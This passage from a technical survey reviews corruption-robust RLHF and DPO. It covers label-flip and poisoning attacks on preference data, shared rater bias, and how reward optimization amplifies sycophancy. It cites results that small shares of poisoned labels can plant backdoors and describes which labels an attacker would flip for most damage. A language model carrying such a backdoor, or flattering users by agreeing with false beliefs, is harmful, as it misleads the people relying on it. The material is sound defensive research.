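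Both the single-agent and the multi-agent algorithms need to know $\eta$, and both assume linear rewards and transition probabilities. Nika and colleagues say they know of no corruption-robust likelihood method for more general rewards. Neither set of guarantees comes with a test on language models.

### Removing the labels that could do most harm

A method from October 2026 is closer to how developers train language models. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference labels without first fitting a separate reward model. They assume a log-linear model, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is a linear function of known features, apart from a normalizing constant.

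Training follows the gradient of a loss. Let $v$ be the feature difference between the preferred answer and the other one, and $q$ the current DPO estimate of how much better the preferred answer is. With the method's scaling constant set to 1, the comparison contributes

$$\big(F(q)-1\big)v\ \text{ if the label is true,}\qquad F(q)\,v\ \text{ if somebody flips it.}$$

The difference is exactly $v$, whatever the current state of the model, so the length of $v$ measures the potential damage from a flip. Swapping the two answers changes only the sign of $v$, so one can compute this length before training, even from the corrupted data. The defence removes as many comparisons as the adversary could have flipped, starting with those with the longest $v$, without trying to guess which labels are false. A softer version keeps these comparisons but reduces their weight.

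This resembles uncertainty weighting, but the length of $v$ does not depend on how many other comparisons point in the same direction. A short feature difference in an otherwise unexplored direction would keep its full weight. The guarantee bounds how far training on corrupted labels can depart from ordinary DPO on clean ones. The bound depends on the fraction of flipped labels, so it does not vanish as the dataset grows if that fraction stays constant.

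In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 (30%) of the labels on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They measured the divergence from a model trained on the clean labels, where zero means no difference.

| Method | Attack on the highest-impact comparisons | Attack toward a chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.155 | – |
| DPO with a penalty for leaving the starting point | – | 0.130 |
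| Removing high-impact comparisons | 0.018 | 0.118, with the same penalty |
| Reducing their weight | 0.064 | 0.123, with the same penalty |

The defence works better against the first attack, which concentrates on the comparisons that the defence removes. Most of the divergence remains under the second attack. In tests on three datasets, the versions with a penalty did better than plain DPO when 20–30% of labels were flipped. With fewer flips, the information lost by discarding comparisons and the bias from the penalty could outweigh the benefit.

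The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of flips. If the limit is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the method discards more genuine comparisons than necessary. The comparisons come from datasets for language-model training, but the main tests fitted a log-linear model to 384 fixed features from a small text-embedding network instead of training a language model. Yang and colleagues also report preliminary tests with small nonlinear models.

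### Several imperfect sources

A label can be misleading even though nobody flipped it. One annotator may favour long answers, and another may misjudge technical ones. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, assume that $M$ sources, which can be people or automated evaluators, each label every comparison. In episode $k$, an ideal judge would prefer the learner's trajectory with probability $p_k^*$, and source $m$ prefers it with probability $p_k^m$. The budget limits the summed deviation of each source over all $K$ episodes:

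$$\sum_{k=1}^K|p_k^m-p_k^*|\le\omega.$$

If the ideal judge would prefer the longer answer 60% of the time and an annotator prefers it 65% of the time, the annotator uses 0.05 of this budget per comparison. The deviations may differ between sources and depend on what happened before.

The regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega,$$

leaving out factors that do not depend on $K$, $M$ or $\omega$, apart from logarithms. A lower bound of the same order shows that both terms are necessary. The algorithm again gives comparisons weights that limit the effect of imperfect labels. With 100,000 episodes, ten sources and $\omega=100$, both terms are 100. Adding another 990 sources would lower the first term to 10 and leave the second unchanged.

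Pooling all the labels as if they came from the ideal judge can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case where this leads to regret of order $\omega\sqrt K$, or about 31,600 with these numbers. The reward need not be linear and can depend on the whole trajectory. The earlier impossibility result for unknown budgets suggests that the learner needs an upper limit on $\omega$ to get the additive bound. Shi and colleagues prove theorems but do not test them on language models.

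The budget applies to each source separately, so all the sources may deviate in the same direction. If every annotator shares a preference for long answers, adding annotators only makes the learner more certain of the wrong probability. With a constant deviation of 0.05, $\omega$ reaches 5,000 after 100,000 episodes and keeps growing in proportion to $K$.

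## Whether errors in human labels fit a corruption budget

Many developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to preference labels from paid raters, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Wrong labels distort the reward model, and the second step then rewards the distortion. The bounds for flipped labels suggest a defence: treat the wrong labels as corruption and use an algorithm that tolerates it. The argument has five premises:

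1. Every answer has a true reward, and the reward model can represent it.
2. The number of corrupted labels $C$ grows more slowly than the total number of labels.
3. The developer knows an upper limit on $C$ before training.
4. The learner chooses which answers to compare and can repeat a comparison.
5. Later training relies on the reward model only where the guarantee holds.

If all five premises hold, an additive regret bound implies that the average loss per answer goes to zero, whatever the corrupted labels are. Some theorems need fewer premises. Ni and Lai's, for example, does not require repeated comparisons but still requires a linear reward and a known limit on $C$.

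### A true reward that the model can represent

A label is corrupted if it differs from the one that the true reward would have produced, so corrupted labels can be counted only if a true reward exists. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no settled preference to report. They draw on sixty years of behavioural research, including a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Other studies found that people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate".

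Some of this variation is harmless. A rater who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which the Bradley–Terry model can describe. Ghafouri and colleagues worry more about labels that reflect no preference and about variation that depends on the wording of the question or the order of the answers. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

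Raters can also disagree because they hold different firm preferences. If one wants a short answer and another wants a detailed one, neither has given a corrupted label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several raters per comparison. Raters preferred opposite answers in 39% of the comparisons in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting cases where every preference was slight. Over 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Factual errors and broken output played a part in only 14% and 24% of them.

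A single reward may not be able to represent such a population, even with unlimited clean labels. Suppose two equal-sized groups of raters compare answers A, B and C.

| Comparison | Reward difference, group 1 | Reward difference, group 2 | Share preferring the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 3 | −1 | 61% |
| B with C | −1 | 3 | 61% |
| A with C | 2 | 2 | 88% |

In the Bradley–Terry model, a share of 61% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.45. A's reward should then exceed C's by 0.90, which predicts a share of 71%, but the observed share is 88%. No choice of three rewards fits all three comparisons. Nobody has flipped a label, and the bounds for flipped labels have no term for this mismatch.

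A reward model still ranks two answers when raters disagree or call them a tie. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate Bradley–Terry reward model on the majority labels of each dataset. In the dataset with more disagreement, the answer the model scored higher had an average win probability of 66% even when most raters had called the pair a tie. The average was about as high when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

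### Random flips, shared bias and manipulated labels

Even if a true reward exists, whether premise 2 holds depends on the kind of error. Suppose raters compare each of two answers with the same reference answer. The longer answer should win 55% of its comparisons, and the shorter one should win 60%.

If a random mistake reverses each label with probability $\rho$, a win probability $p$ becomes

$$(1-\rho)p+\rho(1-p)=\rho+(1-2\rho)p.$$

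For any constant flip rate below one half, the observed win rate increases with $p$, so the better answer still wins more often. With $\rho=0.15$, the win rates become 0.535 and 0.57. The gap shrinks to 70% of its original size, so the developer needs about twice as many labels to detect it.

Now suppose raters wrongly favour the long answer in 15% of the comparisons it should lose. Its win rate rises to

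$$0.55+0.15\times0.45=0.6175,$$

and it overtakes the rival. More labels only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

The table also includes a case where an attacker flips 600 labels in favour of the long answer. The table assumes 10,000 comparisons for each of the two answers.

| | Long answer | Rival | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Random flips at 15% | 0.535 | 0.57 | 3,000 |
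| Bias toward the long answer | 0.6175 | 0.60 | 675 |
| 600 manipulated labels | 0.61 | 0.60 | 600 |

The random flips change the most labels and are the only errors that don't change the ranking. Counting them toward $C$ would be a serious mistake. With 100,000 comparisons and $\rho=0.2$, about 20,000 labels change. In the earlier example for Ni and Lai's bound, each flip adds 50 to the corruption term, so the term would be a million, five times the largest possible regret.

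If the learner knows the flip probability $\rho$, a better approach is to build the flips into the label model. If $F(u)$ is the probability of preferring an answer whose reward is higher by $u$, the noisy probability is $\rho+(1-2\rho)F(u)$. This function is still increasing and symmetric, as the theorem requires, but its smallest slope is $(1-2\rho)\kappa$ instead of $\kappa$. The clean term of the bound therefore grows from about 15,800 to 26,400, and $C$ only has to cover deliberate flips.

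The flip rate also has to be the same for every answer. Suppose an answer should win 70% of its comparisons with the reference, but 30% of its labels are flipped, perhaps because raters hurry through technical text. It then wins only 58%, which ranks it below an answer that wins 60% and has no label errors. Both answers still correctly beat the reference more than half the time, but their order is wrong.

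Bias violates premise 2 because the number of labels it changes grows with the dataset. The bias in the example changes 675 labels in 10,000 comparisons of the long answer and 67,500 in a million. Regret of order $C$ is unavoidable, so no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss goes to zero against every error pattern of this size. The same limit applies to Shi and colleagues' budget for imperfect sources, where sublinear regret requires the average deviation per episode to go to zero.

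Manipulation fits the corruption budget best. If the attacker can flip only 600 labels, the long answer's win rate after a million comparisons is 0.5506, and the ranking is correct again. But an attacker who controls a constant share of the raters can flip more labels as the dataset grows, so premise 2 fails again.

### How common each kind of error is

People don't always give the same label when they see the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when the original preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight. If random mistakes explain all the inconsistency, the flip rate solves $(1-\rho)^2+\rho^2=0.68$, which gives $\rho=0.2$. People who make no mistakes but prefer one answer with probability 80% each time would produce the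 same agreement rate. Either way, the inconsistency belongs in the noise model and not in $C$. With only 75 comparisons, the 68.0% agreement rate is uncertain by about ±11 percentage points.

*RLTHF* (2025) gives indirect evidence that many published labels are wrong. It used a model to identify doubtful labels and reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset, and 20% in TL;DR, a summarization dataset. Training language models on the altered datasets instead of the originals raised their win rate against the same starting model from 51.0% to 55.7% for HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% for TL;DR. The reversals seem to have corrected more labels than they spoiled, but not all of the reversed labels were necessarily wrong.

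Better procedures can reduce such errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports agreement rates of 81% and 76% for people who labelled without language-model tools, and 93% and 84% for a procedure that combined a language model, human curation and retrieved examples. The remaining disagreement is still a share of all labels, so the number of disagreements grows with the number of labels.

Evidence of length bias is mixed. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that in medical comparisons, for both short and long case descriptions, winning answers are systematically longer and preference is negatively associated with safety-critical qualities. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a consistent but modest preference for longer answers, and concludes that length alone cannot distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

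Longer answers may contain more useful information, so preferring them is not always an error. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore uses school mathematics questions, where one can lengthen an answer without changing whether it is correct. It treats length as a problem when wordiness alone makes a reward model prefer an incorrect answer. A developer cannot tell from observed win rates whether longer answers won because of their information or their wordiness, so cannot use those rates to determine how many labels to count as corrupted.

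Raters also favour sycophantic answers, which agree with a user's mistaken belief. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference.

Inconsistent raters can shift ratings in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from their data, the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistent raters had only added random noise around the same average, removing them should not have moved ratings consistently in one direction. But the remaining raters may also hold different values from those removed, so the shift does not directly measure error.

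Working conditions might cause similar shifts. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that long exposure to distressing material could change which answers raters reward. They propose ways to test this but have no data yet.

*SAFER* (2025) summarizes two results on deliberate manipulation, both involving much smaller shares. In one, inserting 0.5% poisoned preference data was enough to plant a backdoor (a harmful behaviour that appears only on certain inputs) in a model trained with DPO. In the other, flipping 0.3% of labels was enough to manipulate the trained model. In a dataset of 100,000 labels, these shares are 500 and 300. The corruption term in the earlier example equals the clean term at 316 flips, so a budget can be informative for manipulation on this scale.

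That comparison concerns average regret, which can stay low even when there is a backdoor. If the trigger occurs in one prompt out of 10,000 and the loss there is 1, the average loss rises by only 0.0001. Some attacks also need more than a small share of corrupted data. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that an attacker who injects new comparisons may need a large poisoned set to mislead training on a fixed dataset.

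### Knowing the budget in advance

A developer might try to estimate $C$ by asking other raters to repeat some of the comparisons, but ordinary inconsistency makes this difficult. Suppose repeated labels normally agree 68% of the time, as in the retest, and an attacker has flipped 0.3% of the original labels. A repeat agrees with a flipped label only 32% of the time, so overall agreement falls from 68% to 67.89%. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 750,000 repeats, and the developer would also need to know the normal agreement rate almost exactly.

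Knowing how the raters work is more useful. If no rater supplies more than 200 labels and at most two raters are dishonest, manipulation affects at most 400 labels. This limit holds whatever the labels look like. But separate accounts are not enough to justify the limit, because one attacker may control many of them.

A similar argument can't bound the number of biased labels, because every honest rater may share the bias. A developer could set $C$ to a large share of the dataset to be safe, but the guarantee would then allow a large average loss.

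### Choosing and repeating comparisons

In bandit problems, the learner decides where to collect data. Yang and colleagues distinguish online RLHF, in which raters supply labels during training, from offline RLHF, which uses an existing dataset. An offline learner cannot ask for more comparisons in a direction with little data or check a suspicious label. The bounds for fixed datasets show that such a learner depends on coverage and may never overcome corruption in a constant share of the data.

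Repeating a comparison works well against independent random errors. With $\rho=0.2$, the majority of five labels is wrong only about 6% of the time. Repetition also reduces the influence of a fixed number of manipulated labels, but it does not correct a bias that all raters share.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk separate two reasons why averaging can fail. Averaging does not remove a persistent shift in one direction, even if raters make their errors independently. Shared working conditions can also correlate the errors, which makes the average less precise. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is 0.1, 100 raters are about as informative as nine independent ones, and no number of raters can be more informative than ten independent ones.

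Repeating a question can still help diagnose the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking it again later with different wording and the answers in a different order. A rater whose label depends on these details may have no stable preference. However, these checks can miss a consistent misunderstanding. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass them, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

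### What later training does with an error

An online regret bound covers answers that the learner chooses while it is still collecting labels. In RLHF, developers often train a language model to score higher under a fixed reward model. This training can produce answers that were rare or absent in the labelled data, and a small average error on that data guarantees little about the reward model's accuracy on such answers.

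Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step with an idealized form of training. If the starting model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the learned reward is $r(y)$, training changes the probability to

$$\pi_\Lambda(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\Lambda r(y)}.$$

A larger $\Lambda$ lets the model move further from its starting point. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing has a reward 0.5 higher than correcting the user. The share of agreeing answers rises to 41% for $\Lambda=1$ and 76% for $\Lambda=4$, with the same number of wrong labels in both cases. A model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would reach 7% for $\Lambda=4$, so the effect also depends on how often the starting model gives the bad answer.

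Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where the user was mistaken. For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the prompts. Keeping the highest-scoring of several generated answers increased sycophancy on these prompts and decreased it on the others. The reward models may have failed to recognize accurate corrections, so the test does not show how much of the problem came from wrong labels.

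The share of biased labels may not predict whether training will increase or reduce sycophancy. Suppose labelers prefer agreement 60% of the time when it is compared with any of nine out of ten possible corrections, but only 1% of the time when it is compared with the outstanding tenth. They then prefer agreement in about 54% of all comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, however, the reward for agreement is only 0.41 higher than for the ordinary corrections and 4.60 lower than for the outstanding one. Corrections therefore have a higher average reward than agreement, so weak optimization reduces sycophancy.

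Training can also make a modest bias much larger. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer responses in the labels, so the modest effect in *Preference learning in shades of gray* is not enough to show that length bias is harmless.

One defence is to judge each new language model by the lowest reward it gets under any reward function in a confidence set, as Mandal and colleagues do for fixed datasets with weak coverage. This discourages training from moving toward answers that the data barely cover. It protects against label errors only if the confidence set contains the true reward function, and a bias shared by labellers can leave the true reward function outside a set that allows only for noise and a few flipped labels.

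### Modelling bias separately from corruption

One reply to these objections is that bias does not have to count against $C$. A developer can instead treat it as model misspecification, with an allowance for error at every input. In the Bradley–Terry model, raising the long answer's win rate from 0.55 to 0.6175 raises its apparent reward by

$$\ln\frac{0.6175}{0.3825}-\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45}\approx0.28.$$

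The rival's true advantage is only 0.20, so a model that allows for an error of 0.28 can account for the misleading labels but can't be used to tell which answer is better. When the allowance stays constant, misspecification bounds also contain a term proportional to the number of rounds, so they don't guarantee that average regret vanishes. A misspecification model still describes shared bias more accurately than a corruption budget does.

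Another option is to treat each rater as a separate source of error. In Shi and colleagues' model, each source judges by its own altered reward. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes random variation from systematic differences between individuals or groups, which a model can learn. If half the raters favour long answers, the developer can recover two win rates, 0.6175 and 0.55, instead of one misleading average.

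However, the developer cannot tell from the labels alone which group is right, because the same data would result if the first group were correct and the second undervalued detail. If all raters share the bias, the difference between the groups disappears as well. Identifying the bias therefore requires evidence beyond the ordinary labels, such as verified facts or a smaller set of labels from judges the developer trusts.

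*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops such a method for a small set of human labels and a larger set of biased AI labels. The same idea could apply to ordinary raters and trusted judges. Suppose both groups label the same 2,000 comparisons between the long answer and the reference. Ordinary raters prefer the long answer in 61.75% of them, and trusted judges prefer it in 55%. The developer then subtracts this 6.75-percentage-point difference from the long answer's win rate in a much larger set of ordinary labels.

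If the two kinds of labels differ only through the bias, the corrected win rate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the trusted labels alone. If their random variation is independent, this simple subtraction has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the developer would do better to use only the trusted labels. If the trusted judges are biased too, the correction preserves their bias.

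A developer who knows what the bias favours can penalize it directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with a reward gap of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5, and the model still agrees with the false belief 30% of the time. Their method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and they have not tested the full correction in training.

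*One Bias After Another* notes that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and lower performance on later tasks. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when developers correct one bias, optimization pressure can shift to others. A model that can no longer gain reward through length might gain it through flattery or formatting.

### Scores that change under harmless rewording

A reward model can also make mistakes that are not caused by corrupted labels. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning or quality should not change its score. *reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models on transformed inputs and finds that they rank answers less accurately than on the originals.

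This looks like a natural application of the max-min objective. The adversary may replace an answer with any harmless rewording, and the developer chooses the answer whose lowest score across these rewordings is highest.

| | Score, original wording | Score, rewording | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

Max-min chooses B. But in the earlier perturbation problem, moving the input changes the objective's true value. Here both wordings have the same true value, and only the reward model's estimate changes. The lower score is no more likely to be right than the higher one. If the errors are independent and average to zero, the average score is a better guide, and A has the higher average.

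The worst score is more useful when later training searches for wordings that the reward model overrates, because a single overrated phrase can then no longer raise Answer A's score. A stable score can still be wrong. For example, a reward model that adds the same bonus to every long answer will score rewordings of equal length consistently and pass the test.

*reWordBench* also trains reward models to give paraphrases similar scores. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ with training score $s$, and an automatic paraphrase $\tilde y$, the loss is

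$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2+a\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $R$ is the reward model and $a$ sets the strength of the second term. Larger values of $a$ made the models more robust, and training on paraphrases also helped with other transformations. Only the first term refers to the training score. If $s$ is too high because of a length bias, the second term encourages the model to overrate the paraphrase as well.

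*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) rewords the goal instead of the answer. Its test gives a reward model a record of a robot's behaviour and several equivalent descriptions of the task. For each description, the model rates the robot's progress from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 or 2 count as failure, 4 or 5 as success, and the test leaves out scores of 3. A contradiction occurs if one wording leads to a failure score and another to a success score. A separate measure records how often a paraphrase reverses the judgment on the original wording.

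If one paraphrase out of ten reverses the judgment, the second measure is 10%, but under the first measure the robot's behaviour counts fully as a contradiction. The first measure therefore depends on the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of reversing the judgment, about 40% of cases would contain a contradiction with ten paraphrases and 92% with fifty. As with the perturbation radius, the user has to decide which changes to allow before a worst-case score is meaningful.
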